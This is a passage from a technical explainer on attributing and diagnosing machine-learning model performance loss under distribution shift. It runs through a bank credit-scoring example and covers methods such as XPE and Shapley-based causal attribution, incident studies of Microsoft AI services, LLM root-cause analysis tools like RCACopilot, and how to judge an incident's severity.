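Change A alone lowers performance by 6 points and change B alone by 1, but together they lower it by 10, so the bank has to decide how to attribute the other 3. The Shapley value, which earlier divided one applicant's score among her features, can also divide this loss, with the two changes as the players. If A comes first, it causes a loss of 6 points and B then adds 4. If B comes first, it causes a loss of 1 point and A then adds 9. Averaging over the two orders attributes (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 points to A and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 to B, which add up to 10.

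The extra three points come from an interaction between the two changes, and neither change would have caused them alone. The model may depend more on debts when it scores younger customers, who have short employment histories, so an empty debts field lowers performance more when there are more of these customers. The Shapley value splits the three points equally, 1.5 to each change, based on a fairness convention rather than evidence about the bank.

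Repairing the feed while the campaign was still running would therefore recover 9 points, not 7.5, because it would move the bank from the last row of the table to the third. Ending the campaign while the feed was still broken would recover 4. These gains add up to more than 10 because either step would remove the interaction, so both gains include it.

The bank has observed only the first and last rows, because there was never a day when only one of the changes had happened. Dividing the loss requires estimating the middle rows, and the proposed methods differ mainly in how they do this.

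### Estimating the loss without new labels

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), a method for operators who have no outcomes for the new data. It needs the model, labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones.

The software first pairs new examples with old ones by optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. If $x_s$ is an old example and $x_t$ a new one, it looks for

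$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{s}\sum_{t} \lVert x_s - x_t \rVert^2 \,\pi(x_s, x_t)$$

Here $\pi(x_s, x_t)$ is the amount of weight that links the two examples, and the cost is the squared distance between their features. With 500 old applicants and 500 new ones, the result is typically a one-to-one matching. The software has to use every old applicant, so when the debts field is empty, it cannot pair all of Tuesday's zeros with the few old applicants who really had no debts. It pairs most of them with people who owed money.

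Next, the software gives each new applicant the same outcome as her partner. Suppose an applicant on Tuesday has an income of €2,000 and recorded debts of zero. Her partner from last month had an income of €2,100, owed €12,000 and defaulted, so the software treats the new applicant as a default too. It then builds mixtures of the two people, taking some values from the new applicant and the rest from her partner, and runs the model on each mixture. In this example, the loss is the distance between the model's score and the outcome, where a default counts as 0.

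| Values taken from Tuesday | Score | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Debts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Income and debts | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last step is to split the increase in loss between the two features in the same way as before. Debts raise the loss by 0.20 if they change first and by 0.19 if they change second, so their share is the average, 0.195. Income's share is −0.025 because the slightly lower income brought the score closer to the correct answer. The two shares add up to 0.17, the whole estimated increase in loss. Repeating this for every applicant and averaging the results gives each feature's share of the bank's loss.

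The method works only if an applicant and her partner really would have the same outcome. Decker and colleagues formalise this by supposing that some transformation *T* turned the old inputs into the new ones. The shift is label-preserving to within ε if the probabilities of the outcomes, given an input before and after the transformation, never differ by more than ε. For a loss of at most 1 in size, they prove that

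$$|\text{true loss} - \text{estimated loss}| \leq 2\varepsilon$$

If the chance of repayment differs by up to 5 percentage points, the estimate could therefore be off by as much as 0.10, which is as large as the bank's entire loss in the example. The theorem also takes the transformation as given, so a poor matching can add error.

A broken feed should satisfy the assumption quite well, because an empty field in the bank's database doesn't change whether a customer repays. Dirt on a camera lens is similar. Concept drift violates the assumption. The software will still give new applicants last month's outcomes, so it will report no loss from the drift. The marketing campaign is harder to judge because its customers are different people, not altered versions of last month's applicants, and pairing them by income and debts may give them the wrong outcomes.

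Decker and colleagues also offer a variant that needs no borrowed outcomes. It replaces the loss with the model's uncertainty, so a feature gets the blame if its shift increases that uncertainty. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) takes a related approach, using a second model to predict the uncertainty of the first and so explain the first model's decline. However, uncertainty can be a poor guide to error. When the applicant's debts disappear, her score moves from 0.40 to 0.60. Both scores are 0.10 from the midpoint, so the model's uncertainty is unchanged and the variant would assign no blame to the move, even though it might get her a loan she cannot repay.

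### How well the estimates did in tests

The XPE tests used four image datasets, one speech dataset and four tabular datasets. The ten shifts were eight kinds of damage to images, a biased selection of speakers, and missing values.

For the images, the researchers distorted pictures of digits, clothing and medical scans with fog, dots, scratches and similar effects. They then restored groups of 64 pixels from the originals, measured how much the loss actually fell, and correlated this change with the importance XPE had given to the same pixels. The correlation averages 0.62 over the 32 combinations of dataset and damage, and ranges from 0.25 to 0.82. Two simpler methods each average about 0.07. One compared the attributions of matched images, and the other counted an attribution only if a statistical test found that the pixel had shifted.

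XPE did best when the damage was local. The correlations on the two medical datasets were only 0.25 to 0.38 for fog and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter the whole picture. In another test, the researchers deleted the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much of the damage remained. It was 20% on pictures of clothing and 96% on chest X-rays.

The tests on tables come closest to the bank's problem. Decker and colleagues chose one column at random, deleted a quarter of its values and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then compared XPE's score for the column with the actual change in loss for each example. With two models on each of the four datasets, the correlation was 0.43 in one case and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the other seven. XPE beat the two simpler methods every time, and they describe its performance as consistently superior,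 but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. These correlations measure how well the scores track the change in loss from one example to the next. They do not show whether the broken column would rank first among the columns, which is what an engineer most wants to know.

High-dimensional data cause a further problem. The method can only be as good as the matching, and a modest sample may be too small to match examples well when each has thousands of values. In the speech test, the researchers turned recordings of spoken digits into pictures with 51,529 values each. To make the task manageable, they matched recordings by the model's internal activations and calculated importance for 32 frequency bands.

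The speech model was trained only on men's voices. As the share of women in the new data rose, XPE gave more weight to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices, while the simpler methods' results did not change. This result is encouraging, but it depended on knowing which internal layer and frequency bands to use. A team with a thousand unrelated features, like Meta's, has no obvious way to group them.

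### Causal mechanisms as the players

An operator who has labels for both periods doesn't need to borrow outcomes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses causal mechanisms as the players. A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, which are shown in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The bank might draw arrows from age to income, from age and income to debts, and from all three to repayment. That gives four mechanisms, any of which could have changed between last month and Tuesday.

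To estimate a middle row of the table, the software takes the old data and changes how much each example counts. Suppose applicants under 25 made up 10% of last month's total and 20% of Tuesday's. Counting each of last month's young applicants twice, and everyone else 0.89 times, produces a population in which only age has changed. The model's accuracy on this weighted population is an estimate of its accuracy if nothing else had happened. For any group *C* of changed mechanisms, the weight of an example is

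$$w_C(x,y) = \prod_{d \in C} \frac{P_d^{\text{new}}(x,y)}{P_d^{\text{old}}(x,y)}$$

where $P_d$ is the probability of the values that mechanism *d* produces, given their causes. The software estimates these ratios by training classifiers to tell old examples from new ones. Once it has a loss for every group of mechanisms, it computes their Shapley values.

The graph is necessary because the same loss can have different explanations. For example, a model might predict flu from a patient's temperature. During an epidemic, both flu and fever become more common. Flu causes fever, so the only mechanism that has changed is the one that spreads flu. Someone who drew the arrow from fever to flu would conclude that the change began with fever. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two such causal explanations produce exactly the same loss but require opposite attributions, and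 they point out that data alone generally cannot show which way the arrows run.

In their main case study, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, then applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. To create a shift with a known cause, they first removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding more older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both regions together.

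The method found a cause that the researchers had planted, and acting on it helped. Nobody knows whether 29.5% is the right share, because the regions also differed in ways the researchers did not control. The graph came from earlier work that inferred it from the same database.

If the graph is wrong, the method still produces numbers that add up to the total loss, so the user can't tell from them that there is a problem. Zhang and colleagues reversed the arrow in a simple artificial example and found that the method then spread the loss over both mechanisms. Leaving arrows out has a similar effect. If younger applicants earn less and the bank's graph treats age and income as unrelated, a change in applicants' ages will look like separate changes in age and income. The researchers accept that such attributions may be less concise but think they can still be reasonable. An engineer would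 waste some time investigating a mechanism that hadn't changed. The method also assumes that the data include every relevant variable, and few banks have data on all the reasons people default.

### Separating covariate shift from concept drift

A team with labels but no causal graph can get a coarser answer by dividing the performance loss between covariate shift and concept drift, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does. The bank would measure concept drift by comparing the model's prediction errors on similar customers before and after the change.

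The comparison is possible only for customers who appear in both periods. If no students applied last month, the bank cannot know whether students repay less often than they used to. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population *S*, which gives most weight to kinds of people who are common in both the old data *P* and the new data *Q*. They train a classifier to guess which period an applicant comes from and give more weight to those it finds hard to place. If $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's average loss on people with features *x* in the two periods, then

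$$\text{total loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new cases}}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population written beneath it. The first and third terms together measure the effect of covariate shift, and the middle term measures concept drift. In the bank's case, the third term would include mistakes about the students.

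To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs, deliberately leaving out their education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.29 points of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, 0.78 to familiar but harder cases and 1.35 to rare or new ones. The standard errors were between about 0.7 and 1.2 points, so only the first figure is clearly different from zero. A changed relation is the correct diagnosis, because people of the same age and occupation are more likely to have a job in Maryland if they have more education. When the researchers retrained the model on West Virginian data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

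The division between the first and third terms is less reliable. In another experiment, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed 2.03 points to familiar cases (the first term) and 5.15 to rare or new ones (the third). The researchers' guide suggests collecting more data when the third term is large, but they reweighted the existing data instead, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They warn that the boundary between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so a user might do better to add them together.

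A broken data feed can also make the method's results misleading. Last month, applicants with recorded debts of zero rarely defaulted. On Tuesday, many applicants with recorded debts of zero actually owe €12,000, and they default more often. The relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed, so the loss will count as concept drift even though no customer has behaved differently. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the possible causes of such a change. If a bank overlooked the broken feed and retrained its model on Tuesday's data, the model would rate people without debts as bad risks.

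XPE has the opposite weakness. It is suited to broken inputs but cannot detect changes in customer behaviour, so the two methods could give completely different results for the same incident.

### From types of change to single variables

Feng and colleagues combine the coarse division with a finer one. They first split the loss among changes in baseline variables such as age and sex, changes in the remaining inputs, and changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. They then calculate how much each input contributes to the second and third parts, without a causal graph.

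Their measure of a variable's contribution is unusual. They suppose that only this variable has changed, predict how much the model's performance would fall for each kind of person, and compare the predictions with what happened. If $\Delta$ is the actual fall for one kind of person and $\Delta_s$ is the fall predicted from a change in the set of variables *s* alone, the value of that set is

$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\Delta_s - \Delta)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}$$

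Suppose accuracy at the bank fell by 8 points for younger applicants and by 2 for older ones, and the groups are the same size. A change in debts alone would predict falls of 7 and 3 points, while a change in income alone would predict 5 and 5. Both predictions have the correct average, so comparing averages alone could not distinguish them. Debts score higher (1 − 2/68 = 0.97) than income (1 − 18/68 = 0.74) because they better explain which applicants were affected. Shapley values then divide the credit among overlapping variables. The final numbers are shares of explained variation, so a value of 0.4 would not mean that a variable caused four points of a ten-point fall.

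In one simulation, the researchers changed only one variable, which influenced a second. Their method correctly ranked the first variable higher, while three older methods attributed the performance loss to the second. In the hospital study, their method attributed most of the 17-point loss to covariate shift, and mainly to shifts in two of 16 diagnoses: a drug-induced or toxic condition, and a mental or substance use disorder in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported present or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more, even with 3,750 patients in each group.

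In a second study, by Feng and colleagues, a model trained in Nebraska to predict whether people have public health insurance was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana. Accuracy fell mainly because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and income contributed far more than any other variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be responsible, because the same income buys more in some states than in others. The method cannot check this guess, because it only identifies the variable. Someone who knows the subject has to supply the reason.

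The method doesn't require a complete causal graph, but it does rely on causal assumptions. Simulating a change in one diagnosis requires an assumption about how the others respond, and the software treats the changed variable as the one that comes first in the causal order. If this is badly wrong, the predicted falls in performance should fit poorly and the variable should get a low score, although a wrong assumption can still fit by luck.

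### What each method needs

| Method | Labels for the new data | Causal graph | Overlap between old and new data | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPE | No | No | Not required, but matched examples must share an outcome | Borrowed outcomes are wrong and the method misses concept drift |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | New values must also occur in the old data | A wrong graph spreads the blame; without overlap, weights become infinite |
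| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No | Some kinds of example must occur in both | There is no shared population, so the division is invalid |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | No | New combinations of values must also occur in the old data | The software cannot estimate the effect of a partial change |

On Tuesday morning, the engineer could use only XPE, because the other three methods need new labels. Those three are better suited to a review after the incident, or to a service like Meta's that gets its labels quickly. A bank also has a problem that these methods do not address. The broken feed changed who got a loan, and the bank learns outcomes only for people who got one. The labelled customers from before and after Tuesday would therefore differ even if the applicants had been the same.

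Data faults are especially likely to break the overlap requirement. If the faulty software had written −1 for missing debts, a value that never occurred before, there would be no old applicants to reweight. Zeros cause a less obvious problem. Some old applicants really had no debts, but if every debt on Tuesday reads zero, the estimates depend entirely on those few people, and a handful of unusual cases could change the result. Zhang and colleagues saw some variance in their own estimates for a similar reason. The other two methods provide standard errors or confidence intervals, which at least let a user see when there are too few relevant data.

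### Newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly fills gaps in these methods. One gap is that an average can hide a serious failure. If accuracy falls by 2 points overall, it may have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of customers and not changed for the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces a two-stage statistical test for this. The first stage checks for a sufficiently large subgroup with an unacceptable performance loss, and the framework then relates such losses to shifts in particular variables.

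*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the causal approach to models that outline lesions in brain scans. When such a model does worse at a new hospital, the scanner may be different, or the radiologists there may draw the outlines differently. In the second case, the model may be no worse than before but judged against a different standard. The paper uses Shapley values to divide the performance loss between these two causes. A bank would face the same question if it changed its definition of default from 90 days' late payment to 60.

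*ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions rather than in its performance. This suits the engineer's first problem, the jump in approvals, but she still can't learn from such an explanation whether the new approvals are mistakes. *ShapShift* criticizes earlier methods for either depending on assumptions about causes, the structure of the shift or expert knowledge, or dividing the loss too coarsely, and the four methods above fit that description.

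The newest of these papers, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), addresses the difficulty of telling faulty data from a change in customers. A data lineage graph can locate a broken job but does not show its effect on the model. Performance attribution methods estimate effects, but they do not explicitly separate a change in the population from a change in how software produces the features. The paper proposes testing both changes together to measure how much damage a data fault does while the population is also changing.

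The bank can easily run part of such a test. Once the engineer knows that the debts field is arriving empty, she can take applicants from an earlier month whose outcomes are already known, set their debts to zero and run the model again. If accuracy falls from 85% to 79%, she has measured the effect of change A alone (the second row of the table) without matching applicants, drawing a causal graph or waiting for new labels.

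## What type of incident is it, and how serious?

The engineer can find out how much damage an empty debts field does by setting debts to zero in old data, but only once she knows the field is empty. At nine o'clock on Tuesday she knows only that approvals have jumped, which several types of incident could cause. Working out the type is worth her time if different types need different responses. A label like "data problem" wouldn't help her choose a response, because it would cover both an empty field, which requires an immediate stop to automatic approvals, and a successful marketing campaign, which may require no response.

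### Grouping incidents by what would have caught them

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a rule. To estimate how likely a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) is to fail in a way its testers have not yet seen, they had to decide when two failures are of the same type. They instructed a language model to group two failures together if the same concrete mechanism would detect or prevent both. The mechanism has to be a specific check, described clearly enough that two engineers would build equivalent versions of it, so general advice such as "be more careful" does not count. There also has to be a way to tell whether anyone applied the check.

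Suppose the bank halts automatic decisions whenever any field is suddenly empty for many applicants. That check would catch both an empty debts field and an empty income field, so under the rule they are one type. It would miss a currency error that turns debts of €12,000 into €120, so that error is a different type, even though all three are feature corruption.

The rule can produce many types. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had a language model describe the main failure in each unsuccessful coding session and grouped the descriptions by meaning. A dataset of 5,001 sessions yielded 538 types. Their procedure examined an average of 3,045 sessions before it could certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type of failure. A bank that classifies incidents this finely should expect to keep finding new types, and it needs a category for them. Li and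 colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if none of the safeguards built after earlier failures would have dealt with it.

They designed this for testing before release and did not study whether operators who sort production incidents this way respond faster.

### What incident records show

Two studies have classified real incidents in Microsoft's AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into four categories. The incidents occurred from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models, mostly language models, for customers.

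| Category | Incidents | Most common faults within the category | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the program that loads a model and computes its answers) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (40%), exhausted memory or other resources (29%) | Add capacity or redirect traffic |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Misconfigured deployment templates (26%), faulty machines (19%) | Restart machines or move work to healthy ones |
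| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing headers, the metadata sent with requests (81%), invalid outputs (19%) | Correct the headers and check them before release |
| Operational | 6 (4%) | Faults during the release of a new version (33%) | Adjust alerts or spread traffic more evenly |

Five engineers labelled the incidents, and when colleagues relabelled a sample of 31, they agreed with the original label about 90% of the time. Part of that consistency comes from a rule that if an incident had several causes, the labeller should choose the one mentioned first in the written summary.

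The categories distinguish between responses less well than the last column suggests. In 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers watched the system without intervening, and in 44 they made an urgent change to code or configuration. Both responses are spread across the categories, so an engineer who knew the category would often still not have known what to do. The largest category also mixes causes with symptoms. A timeout, for example, is a symptom the customer sees, and its cause could be a faulty machine, a wrong setting or too many requests.

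A bigger problem for the bank is that its system produced no errors on Tuesday, whereas Ranganathan and colleagues list an error code for all 156 Microsoft incidents, most often the code for an internal server error. Only about five of those incidents involved invalid outputs, and even those came with an error code. A taxonomy based on these records is therefore useful for classifying AI services that break down, but little help with models that run smoothly and make bad decisions.

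*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat closer to the bank's case. The researchers examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and classified the severe ones separately by symptom, root cause and mitigation. They report only percentages because company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents.

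| Symptom | Root cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance 49.8% | Infrastructure 27.2% | Improvised fix 22.4% |
| Deployment failure 35.7% | Configuration 24.5% | Recovery without intervention 19.7% |
| Invalid output 14.5% | Code bug 21.5% | Return to an earlier version 15.2% |
| | Customer's incorrect use 14.1% | Configuration fix 13.0% |
| | Operator's error 12.7% | Infrastructure fix 12.1% |
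| | | Fix by customer or partner 10.0% |
| | | Code fix 7.6% |

Each column is a separate classification, so the entries in a row do not belong together. One symptom can have several possible causes. For example, a language model may produce gibberish because of a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a badly written request. The cause does not determine the mitigation either. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%, because engineers short of time preferred quicker options, such as returning to the previous version. Improvised fixes, spontaneous recoveries and returns to an earlier version together ended 57% of the incidents, and none of these requires a complete diagnosis. An engineer may therefore need one classification for mitigation, such as whether a recent change can be undone, and a finer one for repair.

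In "invalid output" incidents, the service returned a bad answer without reporting an error. The bank's incident was of this kind. Users often noticed these incidents before monitoring detected them. People reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

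The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. The studies cover different years and services, and an incident labelled "inference engine" in one could fall under infrastructure, configuration or code in the other.

### A sequence of tests

When a model runs normally but gives strange results, an operator can narrow down the type of incident with a series of tests, listed below from quickest to slowest. Researchers have tried these methods separately, but the series as a whole is untested.

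**Service health.** The engineer checks for timeouts, error codes and overloaded machines, both in the service that runs the model and in the services that supply its data. These checks would reveal most of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. If the credit bureau's server has been timing out since midnight and the bank's software replaces each missing reply with a zero, she will find the cause within minutes. Explanations of the model don't help at this step, because a normal-looking chart of feature attributions doesn't show that the servers are healthy.

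**Replay on a clean machine.** She takes 1,000 of Tuesday's applications, exactly as the model received them, and runs them through last week's copy of the model and decision rules on a machine that played no part in the incident. If the clean system approves 40% of them, something in the production system has changed. If it also approves 65%, the model and rules are behaving as before and she should look at the inputs. She should compare scores as well as decisions, because identical scores with different decisions point to the approval threshold. (With a language model, the same input can produce different answers by chance, so she would have to repeat each run several times.)

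Replay can reveal a change in the decision rules, which attributions cannot show. It can also reveal faulty hardware, which attributions miss if engineers compute them on separate machines, as Meta's do. Explanations become useful if the scores differ because someone released a new version of the model. Engineers can then compare the two versions' attributions on the same applications to see which features the new one treats differently.

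**Missing or default values.** If the inputs are responsible, she counts how often each field is empty or contains its default value, and compares this with the control window. Recorded debts are zero for 70% of applicants on Tuesday, up from 20% on Monday. In a model with ten fields, she can read through the counts. With thousands of fields, many will have changed a little, so she ranks them by change in attribution to find the changes that affect the model's output. Neither method shows whether the zeros are correct, so she has to compare the data for a few dozen applicants with a second source, such as the credit bureau's records. She should do this even if nothing is missing, because the currency error leaves every field filled with a plausible number.

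**Shifted inputs with an intact relation to outcomes.** If the values are correct, the customers have changed. Comparing the distributions of attributions, as Mougan and colleagues do, can show which changes affect the model's scores, but only labels can show whether the relation to outcomes is intact, meaning that the new customers repay as often as the model expects. Until the labels arrive, she can look up similar people in the bank's history. If the bank has lent to thousands of young customers without debts and the model predicted their repayments well, the extra approvals are probably sound. If it has never lent to such people, she can't tell whether they are.

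**If the inputs are unchanged but the outcomes have changed**, the incident is concept drift, which doesn't show up in attributions. A bank might see early signs of it in missed first payments, months before it records any defaults. The bank should also check whether anyone has changed the definition of a default, because a new definition would look the same in the data.

The check for false values has to come before the check for concept drift. A broken data feed can look like drift, and the bank may otherwise retrain its model on bad data.

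The investigation should also continue after a positive result, because an incident can have more than one cause. The bank's feed, for example, broke during a marketing campaign. Suppose the engineer fills in the correct debts and the approval rate falls from 65% to 48%. The broken feed then accounts for 17 of the 25 extra percentage points, and she still has to explain the other eight.

### Can a language model name the cause?

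Much of this work is repetitive, and Microsoft has automated a similar process for ordinary cloud software. Its system, RCACopilot, is the subject of Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*. (Yinfang Chen is the first author of both this paper and the study of generative AI incidents.)

When an alert fires, RCACopilot runs a handler that engineers have built for that type of alert. The handler is a decision tree of steps for collecting evidence. A step may query a log or run a script, switch the search between a group of servers and a single machine, or suggest a mitigation. When too many emails are stuck in a delivery queue, for example, the handler checks whether this is a known problem. If it isn't, the handler looks for processes that are blocking one another, finds the most common error message and identifies the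 team responsible.

One of the incidents shows why it helps to collect several kinds of evidence. The alert and the error log showed only that a server could not connect to a host. A count of network sockets, the endpoints that programs use to communicate, showed that the machine had run out of ports and that one process held 14,923 of the 15,276 sockets in use.

Next, a language model condenses the evidence to between 120 and 140 words, and the software looks for similar incidents in the past. It represents each incident as a list of numbers, so that incidents with similar evidence lie close together, and scores the similarity of incidents *a* and *b* as

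$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+\lVert a-b\rVert}\; e^{-0.3\,|T(a)-T(b)|}$$

where $\lVert a-b\rVert$ is the distance between them and *T* is the date. If dates count in days, an incident from a week ago gets about 12% of the weight of an equally similar one from today. The researchers favoured recent incidents because 93.8% of recurring ones came back within 20 days. The software selects the five most similar incidents, each from a different category of root cause. The language model then chooses the one most likely to share a cause with the new incident, or answers that it has not seen this kind before, and explains its choice.

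Chen and colleagues evaluated RCACopilot on a year of incidents from Microsoft's email service, using a quarter of the 653 incidents for testing. They report an accuracy of 0.766. This is a micro-F1 score, which counts every incident equally and here is roughly the share of incidents labelled correctly. The macro-F1 score, which counts every category equally, was only 0.533, so RCACopilot is much better at recognising common causes than rare ones. They don't say whether the test incidents came after the others. If the split was random, some of the "past" examples may have happened later than the incident they helped to diagnose.

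Other versions of the system show where its accuracy comes from.

| What the language model received | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Summary of the evidence, without past incidents | 0.026 |
| Alert details, with past incidents | 0.379 |
| Alert details, full evidence and the handler's other output, with past incidents | 0.440 |
| Full evidence, with past incidents | 0.689 |
| Summary of the evidence, with past incidents | 0.766 |

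Without past incidents, the model was almost useless, partly because it had no access to the engineers' names for their categories. Giving it more information could also make it perform worse. The system's success depends mostly on the engineers who built the handlers and labelled the earlier incidents.

That is a weakness when something new happens, and 163 of the 653 incidents (25%) were the first of their category. RCACopilot can invent a name for a new cause, but the paper gives an example of this and no success rate. In that example, processes were crashing because a disk was full, and the system diagnosed an "I/O Bottleneck", meaning difficulty reading and writing data. Its explanation cited real error messages and sounded sensible. Chen and colleagues consider the answer close to the engineers' own label, but someone who read it might look for a slow disk instead of deleting files.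 The system also cannot help if no monitor detects the incident or if nobody has built a handler for the alert.

Language models do much worse when they have to reason from the evidence without past cases. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) alerts from two test systems, each made up of many small services, and a map of how the services depend on one another. Each case had a single fault, and the model had to propose three hypotheses about its location and type. The experiment took 48,000 runs.

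In the simpler system, with 24 components and five kinds of fault, the best model included the correct location and kind of fault among its three hypotheses 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. In the other system, with 60 components and 15 kinds of fault, it did so 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The models often did no better when they investigated step by step with software tools than when they answered at once.

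Riddell and colleagues also listed 16 reasoning failures and had a different language model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. The average record contained about five. Four failures were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without making progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. When any of these four was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and harder cases may produce more reasoning failures and wrong answers.

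The models had more trouble locating the fault without metrics such as memory use, and more trouble identifying its kind without logs. Removing the records of calls between services usually improved their answers, apparently because there were so many records. RCACopilot also did better when it received less information.

The models in this experiment had at most 104 billion parameters and are now well behind the leading systems. Riddell and colleagues did not test any proprietary models as diagnosticians, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence of what the best current models could do. Real incidents may also be harder to diagnose than those in the experiment, since several faults can occur at once.

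Both studies concern cloud software in general, where a failure sets off alerts. Handlers should also work well for AI systems. The bank could write one for "approval rate has changed" that runs the first three tests in the sequence and has the results ready before the engineer starts investigating. Matching against past incidents will work less well, because it needs a long history of labelled incidents. A bank's credit model may have three incidents in a year, compared with 653 for Microsoft's email service.

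Confused provenance, one of the 16 reasoning failures, is a particular risk in AI systems. It is Riddell and colleagues' term for blaming the component that shows the symptom. The strange scores come from the bank's model, so a person or language model that diagnosed the incident carelessly would blame the bank's model and recommend retraining it.

### How serious is it?

An incident's type does not determine how serious it is. An empty field, for example, could affect three applicants or 30,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how much harm a failure causes. Testing can put an upper bound on how often new failures will occur, but not on the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited damage.

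A team can estimate criticality by asking how much harm each error does, how many people are exposed, whether the errors fall mainly on one group, whether anyone can reverse them, and how fast the harm is growing. Feature attributions don't directly show any of this, and the size of a change in attribution can be badly misleading.

In the earlier example of Meta's method, the importance of debts (coverage times median effect) fell by 0.025 when a feed failed. A marketing campaign that brought in many customers without debts could cause the same drop and put debts at the top of the list, but no one would be harmed if the new customers repaid as the model expected.

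In another incident, the bank's software stops loading maternity pay. The model now receives an income of zero for the 1% of applicants who live on it, and rejects nearly all of them. Income used to affect every applicant's score, with a median effect of 0.06. Income's coverage falls from 100% to 99%, and its importance from 0.0600 to 0.0594. That change of 0.0006 is about one fortieth of the change for debts, so income might not make the top 30. The overall approval rate falls by less than half a percentage point, and the bank's alarm triggers only at five points. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day, it wrongly turns away several women every day until somebody complains.

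The five questions give a better picture. Here are the answers for the maternity pay fault and for Tuesday's empty debts field.

| | Empty debts field | Missing maternity pay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per error | The bank loses money and the borrower takes on a debt she can't repay | A creditworthy applicant gets no loan |
| People exposed | About half of all applicants | About 1% of applicants |
| Concentration | Spread over all customers with debts | Almost entirely women on maternity leave |
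| Reversibility | The bank can't easily take back a loan it has paid out | The bank can invite her to reapply, but she may have lost the home she wanted to buy |
| Speed of growth | Fast, and visible within hours | Slow, but it could continue for months |

Multiplying the number of people exposed per hour by the share of wrong decisions and the harm of each gives a rough estimate of harm per hour, which is also the starting point for estimating the harm of waiting. By this measure, the debts field would look far more urgent, and it is for the next few hours. Concentration and reversibility are hard to express in the same units. A bank could handle them with fixed rules, such as treating any fault that falls mainly on one legally protected group as urgent, however few people it affects.

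Attributions can help here if the engineer computes them separately for each group. Among applicants on maternity leave, coverage for income drops from 100% to almost nothing, which is easy to notice. But someone has to think to check that group, and the bank needs data that identify its members.

In practice, companies often use a single scale. Microsoft's runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. The service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied also uses a level of 2.5, for incidents that have as much impact as level 2 but that engineers resolve during business hours, so the number reflects working arrangements as well as harm. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity generative AI incidents took much longer to mitigate than severe ones, because engineers gave them low priority. A team could easily assign a low severity to a fault like the missing maternity pay, and may then leave it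 unfixed for a long time.

### Incidents that the law defines

Some laws have their own classes of incident, with deadlines for reporting them. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
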